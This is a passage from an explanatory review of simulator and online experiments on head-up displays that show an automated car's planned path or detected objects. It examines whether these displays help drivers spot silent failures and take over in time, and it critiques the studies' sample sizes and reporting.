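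In the second study, participants saw a working display that the researchers had programmed in advance for that route. One version showed the shape of the bend, and the other exaggerated or flattened the curve according to the sideways force the driver would feel. Participants preferred the version that showed the bend's shape, even though their ratings in the first study had closely followed the sideways force. The shape is also easier to check, because the driver can compare it with the road without allowing for speed.

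This display could reveal only large errors. It had 13 pictures for bends in each direction and showed every bend with a radius below 200 metres as equally sharp. If the car calculated a radius of 180 metres for a bend whose radius was really 100 metres, the display would have shown the correct picture even though the car planned to steer too little. A path drawn over the road could show such an error as a line leaving the lane, but only if the display was aligned well enough for the driver to trust that the planned path was wrong and the image was not just misaligned.

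## Do drivers who see the planned path avoid more crashes?

In simulators, drivers who could see the car's planned path took over earlier and crashed less often when the car failed silently. This evidence comes from a handful of experiments, several with only about 50 people each, and the researchers did not all compare the path display with the same thing. Some drivers still crashed with the display on.

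### Telling a safe path from an unsafe one

A path display can only prevent a crash if drivers can read it. The Australian designers of the shared intended pathway, a display that colours the path according to planned speed, tested this online with 394 licensed drivers. Participants looked at six photographs of traffic with the path drawn on the road and answered, for each one, whether a human needed to intervene.

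The researchers made four versions of each photograph, all with the same traffic. The path either avoided the danger or led to a crash, and the other road users either had blue boxes around them or did not. Each participant saw only one version of each photograph.

Participants answered correctly 87 per cent of the time. Anyone who ignored the path would have been right only about half the time, because the same traffic appeared with both safe and unsafe paths. Most people therefore understood the display after a short explanation, two examples and two practice rounds.

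This does not show that the path makes drivers safer, because every photograph included the path. A real driver without the display has other evidence, such as whether the car is slowing down, and may do better than guessing. The researchers also told participants to answer yes whenever the path forecast an unsafe manoeuvre, so participants knew where to look for the error. They also excluded 52 people who skipped or failed questions about what a semi-automated vehicle is.

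The 87 per cent figure is uncertain. The researchers report 3,151 answers, but 394 people judging six photographs each would give only 2,364. At least during practice, participants who answered wrongly had to try again until they were right. Retries could explain at most 411 of the 787 extra answers, because each retry follows a wrong answer and only 411 answers were wrong.

Counting the two practice rounds would almost exactly explain the total, since eight answers from each of 394 people makes 3,152. If the researchers counted those rounds and recorded every practice answer as correct, people judged about 83 per cent of the real photographs correctly. The total may instead include people excluded from the study, because the reported sample for the statistical test of accuracy is 495, the number who finished the experiment. Neither explanation changes the conclusion that most participants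 could read the path.

Participants took an average of 4.8 seconds to answer when the path was unsafe and 6.0 seconds when it was safe. In the lorry example, a path reaching 3 seconds ahead gives the driver about 5.3 seconds to start braking, so a driver who needed 4.8 seconds to decide would have only about half a second left. But the times in the experiment include moving a cursor to a button and clicking it. Participants also had to take in each scene for the first time, whereas a driver who has been watching the road already knows most of it. The experiment used photographs, so it could not measure how much faster that driver would decide.

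Participants answered faster but made more mistakes when the path was unsafe. The researchers suggest that the sight of an imminent crash made people rush. In a car, these mistakes would be the dangerous ones, because the driver would let the automation continue into the hazard.

Mistaking safe paths for unsafe ones matters too, because nearly all paths on a real road are safe, whereas about half of those in the experiment were unsafe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that drivers misread 5 per cent of safe paths and that one path in 1,000 is unsafe. They would intervene needlessly about 50 times for every real failure. Practice would presumably reduce the error rate, but nobody can tell from six photographs by how much.

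The researchers also asked participants to rate their trust in the car after each photograph. Trust averaged 5.5 out of 7 for safe paths and 2.2 for unsafe ones, which the researchers take as evidence that the path helps people calibrate their trust. But participants rated their trust in the car to handle the pictured scene just after answering whether a human needed to intervene in it. Someone who had said yes was unlikely to then report high trust. The ratings therefore largely repeat the first answer, and they cannot show whether trust would fall quickly enough in a moving car.

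The blue boxes made no measurable difference to accuracy, response time or trust. This is unsurprising, because the boxes framed the same road users whether the path was safe or not, so they gave no information about which paths were unsafe. The experiment did not test whether people would notice that a road user had no box because the software had failed to detect them.

### The video experiment

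*Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* (2024) tested the same designs in an online experiment that did include a condition without any display. Participants watched six 10- to 15-second videos of automated driving with either no display, the path alone, or the path with boxes. After each video, they answered questions about trust, situation awareness, stress and whether they would accept the technology.

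With the path shown, participants reported less stress, found the display more useful, and were more willing to use automated cars in future. The experiment did not measure takeovers or crashes, so we cannot tell whether these calmer participants would have been better at catching an error. Lower stress is good when the car is driving well, but could be a problem if it means the driver is checking less.

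The video experiment probably tested the same people as the photograph experiment. Both had 394 participants with an average age of 28.24, and the photograph experiment was part of a larger online study. The only mismatch is that the sample is listed as 64 per cent men in one and 64 per cent women in the other, presumably because the figures were reversed in one of the reports.

### Taking over from a car that has missed an object

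Toyota tested whether drivers would act on its continuous trajectory pointers, the three markers that show the car's planned sideways position. The company recruited 48 of its employees, 41 of them men, and put them in a Lexus cabin inside a dome that moved and tilted as they drove.

Half the participants had the pointers. The other half had a display that showed an arrow from the car's current position to its new one, but only when the car planned to change its path. Both displays also showed the yellow triangle for detected objects.

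The researchers told everyone to keep their hands off the wheel, watch the traffic constantly because the system had limits, and take over if necessary. The car then drove itself along 25 kilometres of simulated urban expressway for about 20 minutes. It overtook slower vehicles and steered around an object on the road. At the end of the drive, it failed to detect another object and headed straight for it.

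Of the 21 drivers with pointers whose data the researchers could use, 2 crashed into the object (10 per cent), compared with 10 of the 23 with arrows (43 per cent).

This is a good test of a silent failure in several respects. Each driver met only one failure, so none could learn from an earlier one. All of them had also recently seen the car avoid an object by itself, so they had good reason to expect it to avoid the next one, much like the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track.

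The pointer group also acted earlier. On average, they put their hands on the wheel 4.02 seconds before the car would have hit the object, compared with 2.20 seconds for the arrow group. They steered hard enough to override the automation with 3.11 seconds left, compared with 2.02. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in that extra 1.09 seconds.

The pointer group's lead over the arrow group was smaller for steering than for taking hold of the wheel. The averages suggest that the pointer group held the wheel for most of a second before overriding the car, whereas the arrow group steered almost as soon as they took hold. Holding the wheel early may have let the pointer group check whether the car would react and saved them time reaching for it later. The averages cover slightly different sets of drivers, though, because the researchers excluded two people from the hands-on-wheel comparison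 who were already holding the wheel.

Even the pointer group took a while to react to what was missing from the display. If the software had detected the object, a triangle would have appeared 8.2 seconds before impact. Drivers in the pointer group had their hands on the wheel about 4.2 seconds after that point, and those in the arrow group after about 6.0 seconds. These delays may include time before drivers saw the object or considered it a danger. Still, they suggest that few people respond promptly when a symbol fails to appear.

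The Toyota researchers think the difference came from what drivers saw during the failure. The pointers kept showing the car going straight ahead, which drivers could compare with the object in front of them. The arrow display showed no planned position, so those drivers had to work out what the missing arrow meant. The pointer group did not have earlier information about a working car's plan, because both displays would have shown an avoidance manoeuvre at the same time.

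Toyota's researchers also suggested, but did not test, that drivers who always know what the car is about to do might feel as if they are driving it, and so keep checking the road as a driver would. People can feel responsible for an action they did not perform if they had a matching thought just before it, a feeling psychologists call a sense of agency. The experiment cannot distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that the pointers made the error easier to see.

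### How large the benefit might be

The pointer group had 78 per cent fewer crashes per driver than the arrow group. The two groups had only 12 crashes in total, so the true reduction could be much smaller or somewhat larger. The 95 per cent confidence interval is about 11 to 95 per cent.

The missing data add some doubt. Toyota discarded results from three drivers with pointers and one with arrows because of abnormal readings. If all three pointer drivers had crashed and the arrow driver had not, the result would have been 19 of 24 against 14 of 24, a difference that chance could easily produce. There is no evidence that this worst case happened, but a few drivers could have changed the result.

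An experiment of this size can detect only a large effect. Researchers would need about 70 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a halving of the arrow group's crash rate. When a small experiment finds a clear difference, the estimate is often too high, because a smaller difference would not have stood out from chance. Larger experiments would probably find a benefit smaller than 78 per cent.

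The US Department of Transportation's summary of these results, *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems* (2024), misleadingly reports that the displays reduced collisions by 56 to 90 per cent. These percentages are the shares of drivers who avoided the object, 13 of 23 and 19 of 21. Toyota did not test a group without a display, so there is no baseline for measuring a reduction.

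When they touched the wheel, drivers in the pointer group had 4.02 seconds left before impact, 82.7 per cent more than the arrow group's 2.20 seconds. The summary describes this as an 82.7 per cent faster reaction, but nobody measured reaction time. Measured from the moment the triangle should have appeared, the pointer group responded in about 30 per cent less time than the arrow group.

Because no group drove without a display, the experiment also cannot show how the pointers compare with no display. Drivers with arrows may have waited for an arrow that never came, and done worse than they would have with no display. If so, the pointers' advantage over no display is smaller than their advantage over the arrows. If the missing arrow or triangle instead made some drivers suspicious in time, the pointers' advantage over no display is larger.

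### Comparing the path with no path

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich compared an augmented-reality head-up display with a baseline display in *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022). In earlier work at the university, Weißgerber, Damböck and colleagues tested graphics aligned with the road for drivers whose main job was supervising the car (*Erprobung einer kontaktanalogen Anzeige für Fahrerassistenzsysteme beim hochautomatisierten Fahren*).

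In the later experiment, 52 people supervised a Level 2 car in a simulated city, and each saw only one of the two displays. The car malfunctioned twice without asking anyone to take over, once in its speed or braking and once in its steering, in varying order. Toyota had tested only a failure to steer around an object, so the Munich results cover a wider range of errors.

Drivers with the head-up display took over sooner, and fewer of them crashed. They also looked less at the instrument cluster behind the wheel, which may have helped them notice the hazard. But many crashes happened with each display, and the researchers concluded that partly automated cars in cities need a fallback for when the driver does not react in time.

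Among drivers who avoided a crash, takeovers were equally good whether or not the display showed the planned path. This comparison leaves out everyone who crashed, so showing the path could still improve driving overall, not just how soon people react. Suppose that without the path, four drivers in ten avoid a crash, all comfortably. With it, the same four avoid the crash just as comfortably, and three others narrowly escape. The average takeover among drivers who avoided a crash would then look worse with the path, even though showing it had prevented three crashes.

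The display also raised drivers' trust in the car and their ratings of its usability, even though the car had malfunctioned twice. Greater trust did not cancel out the safety benefit in this short drive, but it could matter more in a car that rarely fails. Drivers found the task no less demanding with the display.

We cannot attribute the whole benefit to the planned path. The display overlaid several kinds of driving information on the road scene, and Wang and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence for overlaying hazards as well as paths. A driver may have reacted sooner because the graphics showed a wrong plan, or because looking at the road instead of the dashboard made the hazard easier to notice.

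To isolate the effect of showing the path, researchers have to give two groups the same car and the same failure, and show the path to only one group. *Walking the Line*, from the psychologist Kyung Hun Jung's laboratory at Kennesaw State University in the US, outlines such an experiment. Participants in a driving simulator would monitor an automated car with or without its planned path shown on an augmented-reality head-up display. The car could reach its limits and crash without issuing a takeover request, and the researchers would compare how well the two groups took over.

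*Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield* (Jung, Labriola and Baek, 2023), a later study from the same laboratory, examined how the display affects drivers' responses to silent failures. According to Wang and colleagues, the projected path improved those responses, but both this experiment and the Munich one used relatively simple hazards and tested few kinds of information. Jung's laboratory has also set out to test whether the path still helps drivers distracted by music.

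Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment includes a group that sees only the planned path and a group that sees no display, but the researchers designed it mainly to compare the path with object boxes.

The table compares the experiments described so far, and adds a 2025 experiment in which the car was working properly.

| Experiment | Compared with | Failure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian photographs | safe and unsafe paths, with or without boxes | path drawn towards a crash | 87 per cent of answers correct |
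| *Shared intention and shared awareness for conditional automated driving* | no display | participants watched videos and could not take over | less stress, greater willingness to use automated cars |
| Toyota's pointers | an arrow when the plan changes | car misses an object in its path | 19 of 21 avoided it, against 13 of 23 |
| *Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* | a baseline display | one speed or braking failure and one steering failure | faster takeovers and fewer crashes, but many in both groups |
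| Jung and colleagues | no path, in the laboratory's earlier outline | silent failure at Level 2 | better takeover responses |
| Hu and colleagues | two dashboard displays | none, as the car brakes by itself | fewest takeovers with the head-up display |

### Leaving a working car alone

A driver who took over whenever anything appeared ahead would avoid every object in these tests, but would get little use from the automation. A good display therefore also has to help drivers recognise when they don't need to take over. In a 2018 Japanese test that Toyota's team built on, participants used a personal computer and gaming wheel, and saw the car's future position drawn on the road. They found the car's plans easier to understand and made fewer unnecessary interventions.

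In *The Effect of AR HUD on Enhancing the Driver's Trust*, Hu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had eight drivers in their twenties supervise a simulated Level 2 car as it turned at a junction without traffic lights, where a motorcycle crossed its path. In the riskier runs, the time to collision fell below 1 second before the car braked by itself.

Each driver tried three displays, none of which showed the planned path. The first was a dashboard with the car's speed and simple icons for nearby road users. The second added colours to the dashboard, from green to red, to show the time to collision. The third put the same colours on a head-up display, over the road users themselves.

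Drivers took over in about half of the riskier runs and a quarter of the safer ones. They took over least often with the head-up display and most often with the basic dashboard, though the difference was barely statistically significant. The researchers count the fewer takeovers with the head-up display as a success, because the car was going to brake without the drivers' help.

The same behaviour would be dangerous in a silent failure. A coloured marker shows only that the software has detected the motorcycle, not that the car will brake. A driver who learns to sit back when a marker appears could be unprepared if the software detects the motorcycle but plans badly. A path that shows planned speed would at least let the driver check whether a stop is planned. The experiment did not test whether drivers would do so, because the car never failed.

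It does offer some support for putting information in the driver's forward view. Drivers looked at the road for 92 per cent of their measured viewing time with the head-up display and 87 per cent with the basic dashboard, but only 72 per cent when the coloured warnings were on the dashboard. Showing the planned path on the dashboard could have the same drawback, because drivers would have to look away from the hazard to check it. Eight people are too few to show how large that effect would be.

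### Why there is so little evidence from real roads

Researchers have tested most augmented-reality head-up displays in simulators. In the review by Vezzani and colleagues, 65 studies used only simulators or virtual reality, 19 only asked people about images, videos or ideas, and 8 used only real roads. Another 6 combined simulators with road tests.

The main reason is safety. A researcher cannot ethically let a car drive at a pedestrian in traffic to see whether the driver reads the display in time. Road tests therefore tend to involve drivers who are fully in control, and researchers often use parked cars or empty test tracks. Traffic and weather also change between drives, so it is hard to give every participant the same test.

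Most existing road tests concern other uses of the display, such as navigation. In a Swedish master's project with Volvo Cars, for example, 20 people drove two routes with and without navigation graphics on an augmented-reality head-up display. The researchers recorded where people looked and asked about workload and situation awareness. A test like this can show whether the graphics are distracting in real traffic, but not whether drivers would notice a wrong plan.

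Rittger and colleagues came closer when they tested their display of upcoming bends in a car on German roads, but they did not make the display or the car fail.

Another trial shows why it is hard to study crashes in ordinary driving. Engineers lent experienced drivers cars with three prototype displays that warned of risks ahead. Each person had the car for 12 days, including at least three days with each display and three with none. Driving was very safe, with no critical situations, so the engineers could not find any safety benefit from the displays.

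A similar trial of a path display would have the same problem. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software misses a dangerous object once every 20,000 kilometres. Twenty drivers covering 600 kilometres each would drive 12,000 kilometres in total and would probably encounter no failures. To compare crashes with and without the display, researchers would need data from a large fleet and would have to account for differences between people who buy or switch on the display and those who do not.

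Simulator results are harder to apply to real cars for some designs than for others. A simulator can easily line up an augmented-reality path with the road because the computer draws both. Toyota's pointers formed a diagram about 20 centimetres wide that did not have to line up with anything outside. A present-day head-up display could show much the same picture, so the Toyota result depends less on ideal hardware than results from tests of a path drawn across the whole windscreen.

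The length of the drives affects every design. Toyota's participants encountered the failure after about 20 minutes with an unfamiliar display that the researchers had just explained. An owner might see the markers in a straight column for months before they are wrong, and may have stopped looking at them by then. Toyota's researchers list this as an open question. Vezzani and colleagues also note that many head-up display studies use few participants, short drives and a narrow range of tasks.

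Researchers could answer part of the question on a closed track. Volvo's experiment with the inflatable car and the garbage bag showed that they can stage a realistic failure at up to 70 km/h without seriously endangering anyone. A similar test, in which half the drivers had a path display, would measure takeovers and collisions in a real car. It would also include conditions that simulators usually omit, such as sunlight on the windscreen, a narrow field of view and a displayed path that shifts when the car goes over a bump.

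## Is it better to show what the car has detected, what it plans to do, or both?

Object boxes are frames drawn around whatever the car has detected. If the software has missed the stopped lorry, the lorry has no box, which gives the driver a different clue from the planned path. Boxes made no measurable difference in the Australian photograph study, but that study did not test whether people notice a missing box. Wang and colleagues compared boxes, the planned path and both together in a car that failed silently.

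### A missing box and a path through an obstacle

A driver can spot an error earlier from a missing detection box than from the planned path. Suppose a working car usually detects a stopped lorry from 250 metres, which is 9 seconds away at 100 km/h. A driver who noticed the missing box at that point would have 7.3 seconds to start braking, compared with 5.3 seconds for a driver relying on a path that shows the next 3 seconds.

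But the driver has to notice that a marker is missing, without knowing exactly when it should have appeared. Detection distance varies with the light, the weather and the object, so a lorry with no box at 250 metres may still get one at 200. Toyota's drivers took 4 to 6 seconds on average to put their hands on the wheel after the yellow triangle failed to appear.

Boxes also give the driver more to check in traffic. On a street with 20 pedestrians, the driver would have to look for a box on each of them, whereas with a path display the driver only has to check what lies along the path.

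A box around an object, like Hu and colleagues' coloured markers, does not show that the car will avoid it. At Tempe, a box could have framed the woman for more than five seconds, and an operator might have taken it as a sign that the car would stop.

With both displays, the driver can compare the two clues:

| | The path avoids the object or stops before it | The path runs into the object |
|---|---|---|
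| The object has a box | The car is probably working | The software has detected the object but predicted or planned wrongly |
| The object has no box | The software may have missed it, but the path is clear for now | The software has probably missed it |

The driver needs to intervene whenever the car's planned path runs into an object, whether or not the display shows a box around it. The box, or its absence, mainly helps to explain the error and sometimes gives an early warning. For example, a pedestrian on the pavement who has no box is in no danger while the planned path stays clear of her, but a driver who notices the missing box has a reason not to rely on the car if the pedestrian steps into the road.

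### Four displays and six silent failures

Wang and colleagues recruited 24 men and 24 women aged 23 to 42, all familiar with driver assistance, and divided them into four groups of 12. One group had no display, one had boxes, one had the planned path and one had both. Half of each group drove by day and half by night, so only six people used each display in each kind of light.

The boxes had text labels and were blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for traffic lights and signs. The path was the green line described earlier, with its shaded stopping zone.

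Each participant supervised a Level 2 car on a city route in a moving simulator and experienced six silent failures. Three involved hazards in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, something hid the hazard at first. Pedestrians stepped out from behind an advertising board in one and a parked vehicle in another, and in the third, trees and fences blocked the view of a junction where the car was turning left. The hazard, or the object hiding it, came into view 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

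The researchers staged failures by leaving out the box marking the hazard, drawing the car's planned path through the hazard, or both. Participants had some reason to expect a failure, because the practice drive had included a silent one.

The researchers counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by more than a tenth of its travel. The simulator then paused and skipped the rest of the event. Participants were watching a recorded drive, so they never had to complete the manoeuvre. "Takeover success" in this experiment therefore means that the driver steered or braked enough in time, not that they avoided a crash.

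Some of these successes would probably have ended in a crash. Drivers had an average of 1.1 seconds left when they took over, and the standard deviation was almost as large. Even from 30 km/h, hard braking has to begin at least half a second before impact.

### Boxes raised awareness and the path raised trust

After each event, participants filled in questionnaires about their situation awareness, their trust in the car and how safe they had felt. Drivers with only boxes rated their awareness 0.61 points higher than drivers with no display, and 0.45 points higher than drivers with both boxes and the path. The average rating was 5.2 out of a maximum of 7.

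Awareness was higher with boxes than with no display or with boxes and the path together. It was not significantly higher than with the path alone, so the experiment does not establish that boxes are better than a path for awareness.

Trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91 points and averaged 45.7 across the experiment. Compared with no display, trust was 15.5 points higher with the planned path and 20.8 points higher with both the path and boxes, though more trust is not in itself a benefit when the car is about to hit someone. Boxes alone did not raise trust significantly.

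Wang and colleagues suggest that the combination gave drivers too much to look at. They did not measure workload separately, so this is a guess. If clutter was the problem, designers could try drawing boxes only around road users close to the path, but the experiment did not test this.

The staged failures may also have favoured boxes. Wang and colleagues describe them mainly as cases in which the software missed the hazard, an error that a missing box reveals. They do not give separate results for failures in which the hazard had a box but the planned path still ran into it. Boxes alone would look normal in those failures.

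The experiment also cannot show which display suits which hazard. Even when it is working properly, a car that relies on its own cameras cannot draw a box around a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, so a missing box does not reveal a failure until she appears. Boxes should therefore help more with hazards in plain view. The researchers did not test this because their groups were too small to give a reliable answer.

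The type of hazard and the light clearly affected takeovers. Drivers had 1.06 seconds more left when they took over if the hazard was in plain view than if it was hidden at first, and 0.59 seconds less at night than by day.

### Why the benefit is only indirect

No display had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues report 186 takeovers and 32 events in which the driver did nothing, but not how many of each occurred with each display.

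Their evidence that the displays helped comes from mediation analysis, a way of estimating how much of an effect passes through something in between. They supposed that a display makes drivers more aware of the situation, and that more aware drivers are more likely to take over. For each display, they compared drivers with those who had no display and estimated three numbers:

1. a, the amount by which the display raised awareness
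2. b, the increase in the tendency to take over for each extra unit of awareness
3. c, the difference the display made among drivers who were equally aware

The indirect effect is a × b, and the direct effect is c. For boxes, a was 0.84 and b was 0.51, so the indirect effect was 0.43. Adding the two effects gives the overall difference between drivers with the display and drivers without it:

| Display | Indirect effect | Direct effect | Sum |
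|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| Path | 0.33 | −0.34 | about 0 |
| Both | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 |

These numbers are on a statistical scale, not percentages. If 80 per cent of drivers took over with no display, a sum of 0.44 would mean that roughly 90 per cent took over with boxes.

The indirect effect was statistically significant for all three displays, but this does not show that drivers with the path took over more often. They reported more awareness, and more aware drivers took over more often, but the direct effect roughly cancelled this out. In the model, the path group had about the same overall tendency to take over as the group with no display. The direct effect is very uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −1.00 to 0.31, so the path may have helped or harmed.

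The displays influenced how early drivers took over less strongly. Only boxes had a significant indirect effect, though the path's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

A difference in crashes, like the one Toyota found, would be much stronger evidence. If researchers assign displays at random, only the display or chance can explain such a difference. But they cannot assign awareness at random, so other factors could link it to takeovers even if greater awareness did not cause anyone to take over. For example, a tired driver may be less aware and also slow to brake, and a hidden pedestrian lowers awareness and leaves less time to act.

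The timing of the questionnaires adds to the problem, because participants rated their awareness after the event, when someone who had braked for a pedestrian knew that they had noticed her. Knowing the outcome can influence such ratings, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so it may account for some of the link between awareness and takeovers.

The experiment had only 12 drivers per display, so it could also have missed a real benefit. The researchers estimated that it had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. If a display raised the share of drivers who take over from 85 to 95 per cent, and each driver met one failure, researchers would need about 140 drivers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase. Giving each driver six failures would reduce the number needed, but it would still be more than 12.

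### Missing events and reversed results

Forty-eight drivers each faced six failures, which should have produced 288 events, but the summary table covers only 218. Wang and colleagues do not explain the missing 70. Only 32 of the listed events ended without a takeover, so the missing ones could considerably change the comparison between displays.

Some of the statistical tests have as many as 239 degrees of freedom. The number of observations has to be larger than that, so those tests must have used more than 218 events, and readers cannot tell which events went into which result.

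Wang and colleagues contradict themselves about night driving. Drivers in their results rated their awareness 0.25 points lower at night than by day, but in the discussion they write that awareness was higher at night and argue that drivers become more vigilant in the dark. Drivers were more likely to tense their arm or leg muscles at night, which gives this idea some support, but they also took over later and less often. The lower rating is probably correct, because it appears in both the table and the text of the results.

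The brain recordings contain a similar reversal. Wang and colleagues write that a brain rhythm linked to visual attention changed earlier in drivers with higher awareness, but their table shows it changing later, by 0.43 seconds for each additional point of awareness.

The paper's two analyses give different results on whether showing the car's planned path raises drivers' awareness. In the mediation analysis, all three displays raised awareness compared with no display. In the direct comparisons, which correct for the number of pairs compared, only boxes did so significantly, and the paper's conclusion is that the path raised only trust. Car makers would need a larger repeat of the experiment before choosing boxes over a path.

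### What people watching a video make of the displays

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations*, tested a third kind of information, the software's predictions of what other road users will do. The Tempe software got these predictions wrong. A symbol above the woman could have shown that the software had not predicted that she would cross, even while a box around her looked reassuring.

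In the online study, 216 people in the US watched a video of a drive through a busy German city and imagined being in an automated car. Each person saw one of eight versions, with detection, prediction and the planned path each switched on or off. Colours marked the detected road users and signs. Circles above pedestrians showed whether the software expected them to cross, and arrows showed the future paths of vehicles. Real software produced the detections and the pedestrian predictions, including its mistakes and flicker, but the researchers drew the vehicle paths by hand.

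People disliked the predictions. When the car displayed them, people rated their mental workload at 12.4 out of 20, compared with 9.9 without them, and visual clutter at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 2.5. They also thought the car recognised fewer pedestrians. Colley and colleagues suggest that people who saw no predictions had been too optimistic about the car, and that seeing its mistakes corrected this.

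Colley and colleagues' video study gives some support to showing detected objects and the path together. Among people who saw the path, those who also saw the detected objects reported a better understanding of the situation. This support is weak, because the researchers ran dozens of statistical tests and found no overall difference in situation awareness between the eight versions. Wang and colleagues estimated lower awareness with both displays than with the path alone, but that difference was not significant.

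Trust was lower with the planned path (3.11 out of 5) than without it (3.54). The next year, Colley, Speidel and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles*. They first showed 280 people a simulated drive with one of 12 path designs or none. The designs used a line, a double line or a widening cone, with or without colours and fading to show uncertainty. No design did significantly better than no display, and fading generally made the paths harder to understand.

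For a second study, the researchers chose a line that was blue near the car and turned red further away, where the software was less certain. In the Australian design, red means braking, so someone who had learned one display could easily misread the other.

In the later study, 238 people watched a video of nearly seven minutes of real driving. Trust averaged 3.71 out of 5 with the planned path and 3.41 without it. With the path, people found it clearer what the car would do next, but their overall situation awareness did not change. The video showed a calmer town than the earlier study's, and real planning software had calculated the path. Either difference might explain why the path raised trust here but lowered it in the earlier study.

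People also rated the car's steering and speed control higher when they could see the predicted paths of other vehicles, even though every version used the same footage of a car driven by a person.

Neither study can show whether more trust or less was appropriate, because participants could not take over and the researchers did not stage any silent failures. Colley and colleagues note that to test trust calibration, researchers would have to compare cars with different levels of ability.

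### Boxes in a car that did not fail

In *The Effect of Augmented Reality Cues on Glance Behavior and Driver-Initiated Takeover*, De Oliveira Faria, Merenda and colleagues had eight drivers supervise a simulated Level 2 car and let them take over. Each driver went through 24 junctions, half of them with augmented-reality boxes around vehicles and pedestrians.

The drivers took over at 19 of the 96 junctions with boxes and 34 of the 96 without. When they did take over, they acted sooner with boxes, after 3.9 seconds on average instead of 4.4. They also stopped further from the junction, 16.9 metres before the line instead of 11.5.

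This suggests that boxes helped drivers see other road users earlier and made them more willing to let the car drive without intervening. Not intervening was reasonable here because the researchers had not staged any failures. The experiment cannot show whether the same drivers would have noticed a pedestrian not marked with a box.

### Showing reliability or the surrounding traffic

Two experiments at the University of Toronto tested other kinds of information. Hopkins compared a reliability display with a takeover request in 36 drivers who had never used adaptive cruise control or lane keeping. One group saw the reliability display, a stack of seven bars that emptied as the automation became less reliable. Six seconds before a failure, the bars fell below a red line and turned orange, and a beep sounded. The other group got a takeover request at the same moment. Both groups also drove without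 either display.

Both displays improved takeovers. When the road offered clues to the coming failure, such as a junction where the car would wrongly follow the edge line into a turning lane, drivers appeared to take over sooner and better with the reliability display than with the takeover request. But the display's bars had been falling for at least 20 seconds before the beep, and a failure followed every time they fell. Hopkins accepts that this made the comparison unfair.

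The bars could help only because the researcher had programmed them to fall before each failure, so the failures were silent only in the drives with no display. In a silent failure the bars would stay full, which is the weakness Rittger and colleagues saw in such displays.

Hopkins also describes a 2018 experiment by Kraft and colleagues that came closer to showing what the car had detected. One of their displays showed whether the car had recognised the vehicle ahead and the lane markings. Drivers preferred it to a simpler display, but spent more time watching it than the road.

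In *In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles*, He, Kanaan and Donmez tested whether drivers could act before a conflict became certain. They split 48 drivers into three groups. All the drivers used adaptive cruise control and lane keeping in a simulator, and could also play a word-matching game on a touchscreen.

The first group could see only whether the automation was on. The second group also had takeover requests and bars on the road, which showed how hard the vehicle ahead could brake before the car could no longer stop in time. The third group had all of this and a small diagram of the surrounding traffic that highlighted possible conflicts.

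Each driver faced eight developing conflicts, such as a line of cars braking one after another behind a slow tractor. In four of them, the car could not brake hard enough by itself. The researchers recorded whether drivers acted early or got ready to act, for example by moving a foot towards the brake.

Drivers who saw the traffic diagram had 2.6 times higher odds of acting or getting ready early than the first group. Drivers who saw only the requests and bars had 3.8 times lower odds than the first group, and none of them acted early. They also spent the most time looking at the game after the first signs of a conflict appeared. They seem to have relied on the car to tell them when to act.

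In the four dangerous conflicts, drivers with the traffic diagram kept the largest gaps, and the first group, which got no warnings, kept the smallest. The experiment shows that a traffic diagram can encourage drivers to look ahead. It does not show that the diagram helps when an expected warning fails to come, because the other groups always got a takeover request if the driver had not already acted.

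Whether the diagram would help in a silent failure also depends on where its information comes from. In the experiment, the simulator supplied it without errors. If a diagram in a real car relied on the car's cameras and the software had missed the lorry, the diagram would leave it out too. He et al. expect real cars to get the information partly from radio links with other vehicles and the road. These links could reveal a lorry that the cameras had missed, but the car could also use that information to brake.

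### Which of these tests included silent failures

| Experiment | Displays compared | Could people take over? | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | none, boxes, path, both | yes | six for each driver, with every display |
| Colley and colleagues, 2022 | detection, prediction and path in every combination | no | none staged |
| Colley and colleagues, 2023 | the car's path and other vehicles' predicted paths | no | none staged |
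| De Oliveira Faria and colleagues | none, boxes | yes | none staged |
| Hopkins | none, reliability display, takeover request | yes | only in drives with no display |
| He and colleagues | automation status, requests with capability bars, the same with a traffic diagram | yes | only in the group with automation status alone |

Of these researchers, only Wang and colleagues showed drivers boxes around detected objects or the car's planned path during a silent failure. To choose between these displays, researchers would have to stage both missed objects and bad plans, and count collisions for each display. If boxes work because drivers notice when one is missing, they should prevent crashes only when the software has missed an object. A path should help with both kinds of error, and adding boxes to it would be worthwhile only if the earlier clue from a missing box outweighs the clutter.

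## When would a forecasting interface fail to help, or make things worse?

A display of boxes, the car's planned path or both can help only if the driver looks at it, reads it correctly and acts in time. Critics doubt each of these steps, and some think the display could leave drivers worse off than with a plain windscreen.

### Drivers who are asleep or looking elsewhere

A path displayed on the windscreen does not help a driver who is asleep, as the driver at Fairfield said he was, and it helps little if the driver is reading a phone.

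Some designers would put the entertainment on the head-up display too, which at least keeps the driver's eyes near the road. Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs*, tested this with 215 drivers in an Australian simulator. The drivers watched a 14-minute recorded drive as if they were in a Level 3 car, while short documentaries played on a semi-transparent screen in front of them. They also had to press a button whenever they noticed certain road signs, which gave them a reason to look past the documentaries.

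One group had only the film. A second also had coloured bars beside it that grew as the car's uncertainty about the situation increased. For a third group, the picture disappeared when uncertainty was high, and a message to check their surroundings appeared. The fourth had both the bars and the interruptions.

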